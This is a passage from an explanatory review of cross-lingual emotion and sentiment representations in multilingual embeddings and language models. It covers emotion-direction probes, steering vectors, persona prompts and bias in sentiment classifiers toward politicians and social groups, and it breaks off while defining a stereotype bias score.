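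The failed prediction used an averaged arousal axis, which makes sense only if arousal means roughly the same thing in both languages. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that English and Japanese ratings of people's feelings correlated at 0.74 for valence but −0.065 for arousal. Since the speakers' arousal ratings agreed so little, the failure is weak evidence about the model.

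Havaldar and colleagues also measured the probability that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave to sentences such as "I feel proud" and "I feel ashamed" after six short scenarios. They found no consistent difference between English and Japanese. However, they compared total log probabilities, which tend to be lower for sentences that a model splits into more pieces, so totals in the two languages aren't directly comparable.

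Subtracting *ashamed* from *proud* within each language reduces this problem. After "I received an award in front of my coworkers", *proud* leads by 7.1 in English and 8.3 in Japanese. In the published figures, the lead is larger in Japanese than in English in all three scenarios where the speaker receives the praise or award, and smaller in all three where somebody else does. If GPT-3 had learned a Japanese norm of modesty, the lead should be smaller in Japanese when the speaker is the one praised. Six scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but they provide no evidence that GPT-3 had learned the norm.

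### Lost culture or better vectors

The conclusion about English depends on how well the single-language models represent emotions. If they do it well, XLM-RoBERTa has lost something they captured. Otherwise, the languages may have looked different because of noise, which XLM-RoBERTa may have removed.

Different teams trained the models on different texts. The English model was trained on books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages, the Spanish one on web pages alone, and the Chinese one on encyclopedias, news and other web text. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test models people actually used. But they did not compare two Spanish models from different teams. If two such models correlated at only about 0.3, the 0.318 correlation between the Spanish model and XLM-RoBERTa would not be evidence of any loss.

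In the illustration with *joy*, the Spanish model puts *elation* farther from *joy* than it puts *anger* or *sadness*. Spanish culture can't easily explain this, which is a reason to doubt the model.

Havaldar and colleagues' own check gives a stronger reason. When they replaced straight-line distance with a cosine-based measure, the correlations with English in the single-language models became negative: −0.219 for Spanish, −0.223 for Chinese and −0.05 for Japanese. The two measures can disagree because cosines don't depend on a vector's length. For example, the vector (1, 0) is 4 away from (5, 0) and 1.41 away from (0, 1), but its cosine is 1 with (5, 0) and 0 with (0, 1).

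Similarity was still much higher inside XLM-RoBERTa, at 0.454 to 0.647, so the researchers say their findings held up. But a negative correlation means that emotions close together in English tend to be far apart in Spanish. This pattern can't reflect a cultural difference, because English speakers' valence ratings agree closely with those of Spanish and Chinese speakers. The single-language vectors are probably poor at this task.

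People's judgements of similarity also suggest that the low correlations are unrealistic. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotions. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.72. Korean isn't one of Havaldar's languages, and the two studies used different emotions and calculations, but XLM-RoBERTa's correlations of 0.437 to 0.628 are closer to 0.72 than the single-language models' 0.055 to 0.222.

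XLM-RoBERTa could still have erased real differences. Noise lowers a correlation, so a model might make two languages too similar and still score below 0.72. Kwon and colleagues found differences worth keeping. For example, Korean speakers rated guilt and shame as less alike than English speakers did.

Machine translation adds another distortion. The 271 English emotions became 247 different phrases in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and 210 in Chinese. Two emotions with the same translation have a distance of zero, however different the English words are. This may lower the Chinese correlations, but it can't explain why they rise inside XLM-RoBERTa, because both settings used the same translations.

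Researchers could compare Korean speakers' judgements of how similar emotion words are with the distances between those words in a Korean model and in XLM-RoBERTa. If the Korean model matched the speakers better, joint training would have made XLM-RoBERTa less accurate on Korean emotion words.

### How the choice of anchor changes an association

When researchers align separately trained embeddings, they choose which language to map the others onto, unlike in joint training, where no one chooses English as the anchor. They can therefore change the anchor and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* to study gender bias, using fastText vectors in English, Spanish, German and French.

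Their measure compares the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation. In Spanish, *doctor* should be as close to *él* (he) as *doctora* is to *ella* (she). Distance is calculated as 1 minus the cosine. If the first distance is 0.40 and the second is 0.48, the bias for this occupation is 0.08. A language's score is the average bias over 257 occupations, with ten pairs of gendered words in place of *él* and *ella*.

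| Language | Before mapping | Mapped onto English | Onto Spanish | Onto German | Onto French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – |

Mapping a language onto English raised its score slightly, but only the increase for Spanish was significant. Mapping it onto any of the other three languages lowered the score. An orthogonal mapping could not have changed the scores, so the mapping program must also have stretched the embedding spaces.

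Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to grammatical gender, which English lacks and the other three languages have. But mapping English onto Turkish, which has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns, lowered the English score further, to 0.059. That mapping was poor, as only 53% of words ended up nearest to a correct translation. The score doesn't adjust for the spread of the cosines, so a mapping that moves the vectors closer together would lower it without making the embeddings any fairer.

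The English column also came from ready-made mappings, while the researchers made the others themselves. They report using the same settings, but a small difference in procedure could still affect the comparison.

The choice of anchor also had practical effects. Zhao and colleagues trained programs to guess a person's occupation from a Spanish biography and measured how much the programs' accuracy differed between men and women. The average gap was 6.6 percentage points with the original Spanish vectors, 7.1 with vectors mapped onto English and 4.3 with vectors mapped onto French. Overall accuracy was 63.8% with the original vectors and slightly lower with both mapped sets.

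The study didn't test emotion words, but the effect isn't specific to gender. If stretching the spaces can change how far *doctora* is from *ella*, it can also change how far *vergüenza* (shame) is from unpleasant words.

### What newer embedding models preserve

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Havaldar's comparison on a newer multilingual embedding model. Several related tests suggest that differences between languages at least partly remain in such models.

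*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* compares Korean and English emotion adjectives using vectors from models trained on both languages. Some of the adjectives had no single-word equivalent in the other language. These tended to be less similar to their closest word in the other language than ordinary words were, which suggests that joint training had not forced every word onto a counterpart. A classifier based on these similarities found 18 of 19 such Korean words and 26 of 27 such English ones, but it also flagged some words that do have equivalents. The two groups were generally easier to separate without an added orthogonal mapping between the languages, as one would expect if mapping hides some real differences.

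These models learned from only two languages, so Korean has a much larger role in them than in most multilingual models. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, using words placed in a shared sentence. The concept itself accounted for 64.4% of the variation among vectors, a constant shift for each language accounted for 3.8%, and the remaining 31.8% was specific to a concept in a particular language. A constant shift doesn't change the distances among a language's own words, so only the last part could contain differences like those Havaldar measured. That part also includes noise and translation errors.

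XLM-RoBERTa may keep more language-specific information about emotion than the distance comparison suggests. Singh and colleagues trained it to classify emotions in English sentences, then recorded which of its units responded to emotions in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units responded in all four languages, and about 35% in only one. Of these single-language units, 111 responded only in Arabic, 98 only in Japanese and 13 only in Slovenian. The classifier performed poorly, though, with macro F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44, so some units may have responded to wording or topic instead of emotion.

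*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) reports that stereotyped associations in four commercial embedding models were stronger in English than in Indian languages, especially Bengali. The scores would have been equal if the models gave translations identical vectors. But the difference may reflect better English vectors rather than a difference between speakers.

### Whether English still pulls

Training a model on a second language can also change how it represents English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design and source of English text. They trained some only on English and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and German. After an orthogonal mapping, the researchers compared the positions of 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as *red* against *white*.

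In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random starts differed from one another. This held even when the two kinds of model had seen the same amount of English. The differences were small in the vectors that enter the network and largest, on average, in its middle layers. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

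English was therefore not a fixed reference point in these models. The experiment did not test whether English concepts moved towards the associations of the second language, and each bilingual condition had only one training run. The same design could test Havaldar's claim properly by training models on Spanish with and without English and measuring where the Spanish emotion words move.

Two papers cite conflicting evidence about how much language models favour English. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that models' internal representations lean towards English, or towards whichever other languages dominate the training data. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that representations shared across languages depend little on the mix of languages in the training data. If that finding is right, similarity to English may often reflect a common structure that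 English speakers had no special part in shaping.

The clearest recent sign of a pull towards English comes from chatbots. Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, models from 2024, to rate the similarity of the emotion pairs that people had rated.

| Model and prompt language | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
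| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Even in Korean, both models matched English speakers better. A model that copied English speakers exactly would correlate at 0.72 with Korean speakers, so switching to Korean moved the answers only slightly towards Korean speakers. Noisier Korean ratings are unlikely to explain this, because each pair had about 14 Korean ratings and 16 English ones. However, the researchers chose the emotions in English and translated them, which may favour English. Unlike the XLM-RoBERTa experiment, this one compares the models with people in both languages, so better vectors can't explain the result.

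## Emotion directions inside large language models and whether languages share them

Kwon and colleagues judged chatbots by their answers, but researchers who can see a model's internal activity can also look for a direction along which an emotion increases, as Sikora and colleagues did in static embeddings. Several recent studies report that a language model's emotion directions are nearly the same in different languages. Another study found that a model's judgements of whether words are pleasant changed sharply with the language of the prompt. These findings are compatible because the same word can have different positions in different languages, even on a shared axis from negative to positive.

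### Extracting a direction and reading it

Each layer of a large language model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a new vector, called a hidden state. To find the direction for an emotion, researchers run the model on many texts that express it, average the hidden states, and subtract the average for texts without it:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot d}{|d|}$$

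Here μ is an average, *d* is the direction and *h* is the hidden state of a new text. The score, or projection, measures how far *h* lies along *d*.

If joyful stories have an average hidden state of (7, 5) and other stories average (4, 1), the joy direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new sentence with the hidden state (5, 5) scores (5×3 + 5×4)/5 = 7. The average joyful story scores 8.2 and the average other story 3.2, so the new sentence looks fairly joyful.

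Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this method to extract vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories in which a character felt each emotion. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which the activity varied most on emotionally neutral text, because these have little to do with emotion.

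A probe is a simple tool that reads a property from hidden states. One kind is the projection, which *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses to move a robot's face while a model is still writing its reply. Another is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which hidden states go with which emotion.

A successful probe doesn't show that a model represents an emotion in any deep sense. One of Sofroniew's stories for *desperate* is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. It never uses the word, but it contains many words that often occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaged static word vectors, which involve no language model, can also be used to identify emotions in stories that don't name them. Probes built on the stories did only moderately better than probes built on the emotion words alone. A probe that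 works in both Spanish and English may therefore be detecting little more than topics common to sad texts in both languages, such as funerals.

### One emotional space for English and five other languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for one set of directions that would capture all the main emotions. They used neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express different emotions, so that the versions differed mainly in emotion. They averaged the hidden states in each sentence and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these averages varied most. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the leading direction resembled valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other.

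They then compared this space with hidden states from eight collections of human-written text in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. For each emotion, they measured the cosine between its average vector in the human text and its average vector in the rewritten sentences. They also fitted a linear mapping between the two sets of hidden states and recorded the remaining average squared error. They trained probes on the rewritten sentences and tested them on the human text. Each cell in the table gives the result for English first, then for the other languages.

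| Model | Cosine | Alignment error | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84, 0.84 | 1.81, 1.81 | 47%, 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.89 | 40%, 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.88, 0.83 | 1.90, 1.86 | 42%, 45% |
| OLMo 2, chat version | 0.90, 0.89 | 1.03, 0.97 | 47%, 45% |
| Ministral | 0.94, 0.93 | 1.73, 1.69 | 39%, 45% |

Results for the other languages are about as good as for English on every measure, which is the main evidence for a shared space. The probes are better than chance but far from accurate. Random guessing among nine emotions would be right about 11% of the time, though the chance level varies because the collections use different labels.

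The alignment error is less informative than it looks because it has no natural scale and its standard deviation is larger than its average in every row. The mapping can also hide some differences between languages, as a mapping between static embeddings can. The texts differ in genre too. The German ones are plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the French ones are for children, and the English ones are mostly social media posts and headlines. This variety makes the similar scores more impressive, but a gap between two languages would have been hard to interpret because genre could have caused it.

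Reichman and colleagues also measured how well the distances between texts were preserved. In the chat version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers distorted them severely, in English as well as in the other languages. They therefore claim only that emotions lie in similar directions, not that the distances match. Their result is compatible with that of Havaldar and colleagues, who compared distances and found large differences between languages.

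The shared space also affects what the models do. Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift hidden states within this space towards a chosen emotion. In Llama, this raised the share of texts that the model labelled with that emotion from 9% to 83% in English, and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. All of these tests concern whole passages with labels such as *sad* or *angry*. They show that sad Hindi stories resemble sad English tweets inside the model, but they don't measure whether the Hindi word for pride is as pleasant as the English one.

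### Vectors for the task of detecting emotion

Cosines between languages are even higher for function vectors, which represent a task instead of an emotion. Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of the resulting activity passes through particular attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs over many such prompts. When researchers add it to the model's activity, the model tends to perform the task without any examples.

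In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made separate function vectors for English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, using prompts that each contained five sentences labelled with their emotions. The cosine similarities between the languages' vectors were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

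The vectors also worked across languages. Without examples, Qwen's macro F1 score for detecting emotions in German sentences was 16.9 out of 100. Adding the German vector raised it to 41.9, and adding the English one raised it to 44.1. For Russian sentences, the score rose from 52.5 to 74.5 with the Russian vector and to 72.1 with the English one.

In another experiment, Xue and colleagues added irrelevant options, such as colours and nations, to the list of possible answers. Qwen's score for English fell to 0.6. For a sentence about someone whose heart dropped, for instance, it output "yellow". With a function vector, it output "fear", and the English score rose to as much as 50.2, which it reached with the vector from Spanish. This suggests that the vector mainly supplies the information that the answer should be an emotion.

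A function vector shared across languages isn't evidence that their words carry the same emotion. Two examiners, one in Madrid and one in Moscow, can follow the same instruction to name the emotion in a sentence and still disagree about a sentence on pride. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it loses most of what is particular to *pride* or *shame*.

The prompt format may also partly explain the high cosines. Xue and colleagues summed the average outputs without subtracting a baseline, so any activity from reading five examples and a question stays in all five vectors and makes them more alike. Comparing them with function vectors for an unrelated task, such as naming the topic of a sentence, would show how much of the similarity is specific to emotion. High cosines between languages aren't unique to emotion. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar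 (2025) extracted vectors for topics from four larger models and found cosines of about 0.8 across languages.

### Testing for a shared valence axis

A direction built from single words is more comparable to static embeddings. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of very negative words from that of very positive words. They used three small open models and words from 11 languages, including Basque, Hausa and Javanese. Each language's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more with the direction from all the languages pooled.

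They also added the directions to a model's activity while it continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer". A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. In Google's Gemma-3, adding the direction from English words succeeded 90.7% of the time in German and 82.3% in Indonesian, almost exactly as often as adding the pooled direction. The English direction succeeded less often than the pooled one in Basque (54.7% against 60.7%) and Sundanese (25.6% against 27.2%).

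The low scores in smaller languages could arise even if these languages share the same valence axis, because the added vector may be too large. In Gemma-3, hidden states for Javanese text have a length of about 2,000, while the pooled sentiment vector has a length of about 5,000. Adding the vector at full strength can make the model stop producing Javanese, which counts as a failure even if the axis points the right way.

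A smaller-scale method found much less agreement between languages. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a valence axis from nine short emotional stories, each in 50 paraphrases. When they extracted the axis separately in different languages, the cosine similarity between the axes was 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French.

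Part of the conflict probably comes from the methods. A long list of words averages out random error far better than nine stories do. Laurent's comparison also favours agreement, because the pooled direction includes the words of each language it is compared with. Low cosines, meanwhile, can appear even when the language stays the same. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for the valence direction in every layer of Apertus-8B, an open model. With stories the model had written, no two layers' directions had a cosine above 0.49.

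Extraction settings also affect the results. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how 20 emotions were arranged inside a model under different settings, such as the number of sample stories, the layer and the position in the text. In both models tested this way, the arrangements from different settings were almost uncorrelated (0.02 to 0.03). Researchers comparing two languages therefore need to use identical settings for both. They also need a baseline comparing English with English, like the one for the semantic alignment score. If English directions from two sets of texts had a cosine of only 0.5, Radwan's 0.47 between English and Spanish would not indicate a difference between the languages.

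### Asking a model to judge words as a Dutch or Chinese speaker

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, asked Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B whether single words were positive or negative, with instructions to answer as a native speaker of English, Dutch or Chinese. In some prompts the speaker knew only one language, and in others they also knew English. The words came from a well-known set of English affective norms and were translated into Dutch and Chinese. The correct answers came from the English ratings.

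Unusually, the supposed Dutch speaker judged Chinese words spelled in Latin letters, and the supposed Chinese speaker judged Dutch words. Yuan and colleagues followed earlier research on how people judge unfamiliar words by their sound. Dutch speakers tend to hear Chinese words that begin with *m* or *n* as negative, while Chinese speakers tend to hear Dutch words that begin with those letters as positive.

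| Speaker in the prompt | Words shown | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Dutch only | Chinese, in Latin letters | 56.2% | 21.0% |
| Dutch and English | Chinese, in Latin letters | 49.7% | 67.5% |
| Chinese only | Dutch | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| Chinese and English | Dutch | 82.8% | 25.8% |

Llama's agreement with the English ratings fell by 43 percentage points when it answered as a Dutch speaker and by about 12 when it answered as a Chinese speaker. Qwen's fell by 75 and 61 points, respectively. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models adjust their judgements to the speaker's language in ways that resemble human perception.

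These gaps are much too large to reflect how Dutch and Chinese speakers feel. English valence ratings agree closely with Dutch and Chinese ones, so speakers of these languages seldom disagree about whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. When Qwen answered as a Chinese speaker, it labelled the Dutch word *dood* (death) positive. A Chinese speaker who knows no Dutch might well guess that, but the answer is unrelated to the feelings that the Chinese word for death evokes.

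Guessing can't explain all of the results either. Random guesses between two answers should be right about half the time, but Qwen scored as low as 21%. The scoring accepted only exact answers, so "joyful" counted as wrong where "positive" was expected. Qwen probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognize.

### What the probes found

Yuan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the English label, positive or negative, from the hidden states in every tenth layer. In Llama, with English words and an English speaker, accuracy was 48% in the first layer, 91% in the tenth and above 99% from the thirtieth of 80 layers onwards. Accuracy reached about 90% in the deeper layers with the Chinese speaker, but with the Dutch speaker it levelled off at 74% and then fell to 59% in the last layer.

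The order was the same in Qwen. Accuracy was nearly perfect for English from the tenth layer, above 85% for the Chinese speaker in the middle and deeper layers, and below 75% for the Dutch speaker. When the Dutch speaker also knew English, accuracy dropped to about 54% in the deepest layer.

The researchers suggest that a Chinese identity produces stronger representations of valence than a Dutch one, but the choice of words offers a simpler explanation. Under the Chinese identity, the model was given Dutch words, many of which look almost English, like *restaurant* and *probleem*. Under the Dutch identity, it was given Chinese words in the Latin alphabet, without tone marks. These spellings are often ambiguous, and the model can't represent a word's valence without identifying the word. For example, *qu*, the spelling given for *worm*, is also the spelling of the verb "to go".

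When Qwen answered as a Chinese speaker, it gave the expected answer for only 35.5% of the words, but a probe could recover the expected label from its hidden states more than 85% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed to label many of the words that Qwen got wrong. Changing the prompt affected Qwen's answers far more than its representation of the words.

### A shared axis and a word's place on it

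Two languages can share a valence axis but differ in where a particular word falls on it. The studies of directions, which seem to show that emotion is the same in every language, therefore need not conflict with the study of word judgements, which seems to show that it depends on the language. An invented example with two languages inside one model illustrates this.

| Word | Vector in language A | Score in A | Vector in language B | Score in B |
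|---|---|---|---|---|
| *joy* | (4, 1) | 4 | (3, 2) | 3 |
| *praise* | (2, 3) | 2 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| *grief* | (−4, 1) | −4 | (−3, 2) | −3 |
| *insult* | (−2, 3) | −2 | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| *pride* | (2, 2) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |

The axis comes from the first four words. In language A, the positive words average (3, 2) and the negative words average (−3, 2), so the direction is (6, 0). In language B, the averages are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which give the same direction. The two axes have a cosine of 1, and a word's score is the first number in its vector. But *pride* scores 2 in A, which makes it pleasant, and −1 in B, which makes it mildly unpleasant.

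Adding *pride* to the words that define the axis would hardly help to detect this. Suppose the axis came from 100 positive and 100 negative words in each language, with *pride* among the positive ones. Moving *pride* from 2 to −1 would reduce the difference between the positive and negative averages from 6 to 5.97 without changing the axis's direction.

Conversely, as with separately trained embeddings, rotating all of B's vectors could reduce the cosine between the two axes to 0 without changing any word's score on its own language's axis. So even if Radwan's low cosines are accurate, they don't show that French and English speakers feel differently about anything.

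Laurent and colleagues used machine translations of English words and kept the English ratings, so a word that is pleasant in English but not in Javanese stays on the Javanese list of positive words. They acknowledge this, describing the universality they found as "mathematical rather than cultural". Developers who used a direction derived from these lists to make Javanese text more positive could make it positive by English standards, adding to the pull towards English that Havaldar and colleagues described.

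The best evidence on both questions comes from *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examined two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activity down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment and many of them easy for people to interpret. The researchers identified features that responded to words for 26 emotions, separately in English and Chinese. They then used the features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words.

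The features shared by both languages predicted valence and arousal about as well as the full set of features. Features that belonged to neither language's emotion words did significantly worse. This supports a shared basis for emotion in the two languages. But predictions fitted to English ratings and applied to Chinese words, or the other way round, were less accurate than predictions within one language. The same features therefore relate to ratings somewhat differently in the two languages, as expected if some words sit at different points on a shared axis.

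The loss of accuracy may reflect real differences in feeling, but it may also arise because the two sets of ratings come from different people and cover different words, or because the models represent Chinese words less well. Researchers could estimate the effect of changing raters by fitting the prediction to one set of English ratings and testing it on an older English set. If accuracy fell by nearly as much as it did between English and Chinese, little of the loss would be due to language.

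## Sentiment towards politicians and social groups in multilingual models

A word can have more pleasant associations in a model's Spanish than in its English, but the difference matters only when it changes what the model writes about people or how it classifies them. In the Chinese headline experiment, slanted embeddings changed which mistakes a program made. It is harder to tell whether the same happens with people's names and words for social groups, because associations and decisions have to be tested separately.

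### Words that models put next to politicians' names

In *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) studied the words that models generate around the names of about 250,000 politicians. The study, first released in 2021, took the names from Wikidata, a public database, which listed about four male politicians for every female one. It covered Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper gives the number of multilingual models as six but lists five: multilingual BERT and two sizes each of XLM and XLM-RoBERTa.

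These models learn by filling in missing words. The researchers gave them a name with a blank beside it and recorded the adjectives and verbs that the models ranked as most likely to fill the blank. They reduced each word to its dictionary form, because otherwise Spanish *bonita* would go with women simply because its ending is feminine. They then measured how strongly a word *w* goes with a gender *g*, using pointwise mutual information:

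$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,g) = \log\frac{p(w \mid g)}{p(w)}$$

If a model produces a word for 6% of female politicians and 2% of all politicians, its score for women is log 3, or about 1.1. A word equally common for both genders scores 0. In models trained only on English, *divorced* scored 1.5 for women and −2.4 for men.

To add sentiment, Stańczak and colleagues used dictionaries of positive, negative and neutral words in each language. They fitted a statistical model to find the 100 adjectives most typical of each gender and measured how often these were positive or negative. The table shows the positive share minus the negative share, in percentage points, calculated from their estimates for multilingual BERT. (The French figure for women corrects a probable misprint, without which the shares don't add up to 100%.)

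| Language | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −21.6 | −5.5 | 16.1 |
| Russian | −4.9 | −2.6 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 18.5 | 18.2 | −0.3 |
| Hindi | 2.2 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| French | −1.0 | −7.7 | −6.7 |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 2.0 | −7.1 |
| Spanish | 20.3 | 11.9 | −8.4 |

The words favoured women in English and men in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. According to the same estimates, switching to XLM-RoBERTa moves the gap in every language 6.4 points towards men, which would reverse the small gap in Russian.

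The English results stand out, but the researchers kept the top 20 adjectives for each name in English and the top 100 in every other language, because they expected English to produce a wider vocabulary. A model's first 20 guesses may differ in tone from its next 80. Running English again with 100 adjectives would show how much of the contrast comes from the different cutoffs.

The sentiment labels are also rough. In Spanish, the negative words most typical of women include *fundadora* (founder), and the positive ones most typical of men include *gratis* (free of charge). Even correct labels can mislead. In the English-only models, the positive words for women were *beautiful*, *lovely* and *sweet*, while those for men were *bold*, *renowned* and *mighty*. Both lists count as praise, but a politician might well prefer to be described with the second.

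Most of the 250,000 politicians are obscure, and the models may have learned little about them beyond what a first name suggests. If so, the scores reflect associations with women's and men's names more than sentiment towards the politicians themselves. Stańczak and colleagues assume that the names appeared in the models' training data, since every politician has a Wikipedia page in at least one of the languages.

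*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and had seven models classify the sentiment towards each politician, in six languages. Since only the name changes, any difference between the labels must come from the name. Bias was stronger in Western languages and in larger models, whereas Stańczak and colleagues had found no significant effect of model size.

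### One feeling, opposite labels

*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023) tested whether sentiment classifiers treat social groups differently in Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish. The researchers fine-tuned two already trained models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, by training them further on text labelled positive or negative, mostly product reviews and social media posts.

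They then filled sentence templates with words for different groups. In one template, everyone hates the group, and in another, a summit is a wonderful event to celebrate it. Human translators translated the templates into the other languages. The groups included five racial categories, six religious ones (counting atheism) and 17 nationalities, each with male and female subjects.

The multilingual BERT classifier labelled the English sentence "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive and its Chinese translation negative. When the woman was Asian, it labelled the English sentence negative and the Chinese one positive. Both positive labels are mistakes, because hopelessness is a negative feeling in both languages. A helpline that used this classifier to find people in distress would miss the Black woman who wrote in English.

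Levy and colleagues used averages because one pair of sentences can't show a general pattern. Suppose the probability of a positive label averages 0.7 for sentences about Christians, 0.6 for Buddhists and 0.5 for Muslims. The overall average is 0.6, so Christians score 0.1 above it and Muslims 0.1 below. They measured overall bias by how much the groups' scores vary, so the bias would be zero if every group got the same score.

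These are the XLM-RoBERTa results for sentences about women:

| Language | Black women, compared with the average for all racial groups | Majority religion | Other religions, compared with the majority religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.059 | Christianity | −0.081 |
| Spanish | −0.104 | Christianity | −0.109 |
| Italian | −0.102 | Christianity | −0.113 |
| Chinese | −0.150 | Buddhism | −0.052 |
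| Hebrew | −0.120 | Judaism | – |

Sentences with the word *Black* scored below average in all five languages and both models, but sentences with *African American* did not. The classifiers also gave higher scores to nationalities whose countries have the language as an official one, such as Israelis in Hebrew. Americans and Canadians scored above average, and Russians below average, in all the languages except Hebrew, which the researchers analysed separately. Scores for other groups varied by language. In XLM-RoBERTa, for example, atheists scored well in Spanish but not in English.

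No language was consistently the least biased. The model often mattered more than the language. For English sentences about women of different religions, the variation was 0.071 in multilingual BERT and 0.010 in XLM-RoBERTa. For race, the variation was instead larger in XLM-RoBERTa (0.090) than in multilingual BERT (0.027).

Levy and colleagues tested the classifiers on the same film subtitles in every language, because a difference in bias could reflect a difference in accuracy. Multilingual BERT was right 79% of the time in English but only 63% in Hebrew, so they analyzed Hebrew separately. Its accuracy in the other languages was between 72% and 73%, but the test had only 187 subtitles, too few to rule out moderate differences among those languages.

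### Training on one language or several

The same researchers compared classifiers fine-tuned on one language with those fine-tuned on all five. Training on all five increased the variation between groups in most cases, with the exception of race in English and Italian. For nationality with female subjects, the variation rose from 0.070 to 0.121 in Spanish and from 0.078 to 0.202 in Hebrew.

This effect concerns a later stage of training than the weakened preferences in multilingual embeddings, which it seems to contradict. When Levy and colleagues changed the languages in the original training, before fine-tuning, the effect had no consistent direction. In Chinese, for instance, multilingual training reduced the variation for race from 0.050 to 0.034 but raised it for religion from 0.063 to 0.122.

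Mixing text types may explain part of the fine-tuning result. The English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews, while the Hebrew and Italian ones came from other sources. When the researchers fine-tuned only on Amazon reviews in those three languages, combining the languages changed the predictions less. The combined training set was presumably also larger, which could make a classifier more confident and so spread its scores further apart. A fairer test would hold the number of examples constant.

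### Spain and Mexico share a language

Levy and colleagues used one translator for each language and acknowledge that a translation may suit one region better than another. Sun's November 2026 audit, *From Language to Country to Valence*, compared countries that share a language. It used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German that contained stereotypes about gender, race or religion. Sun translated only the search terms, so the posts kept their local wording. Half of the Spanish posts came from communities linked to Spain and half from communities linked to Mexico. The English posts came from Canadian and Australian communities.

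Each post became a choice between a version that fitted the stereotype and one that didn't. For example, a Spanish sentence about working at a technology company had blanks for the subject and the job, and the model chose between *él* with *ingeniero* (he, engineer) and *ella* with *ingeniera*. Filling both blanks together kept the grammar from revealing the answer. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, made each choice ten times. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

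If a model picks the stereotypical version X times out of ten, its score is

$$B = \frac{2\,|X - 5|}{10}$$

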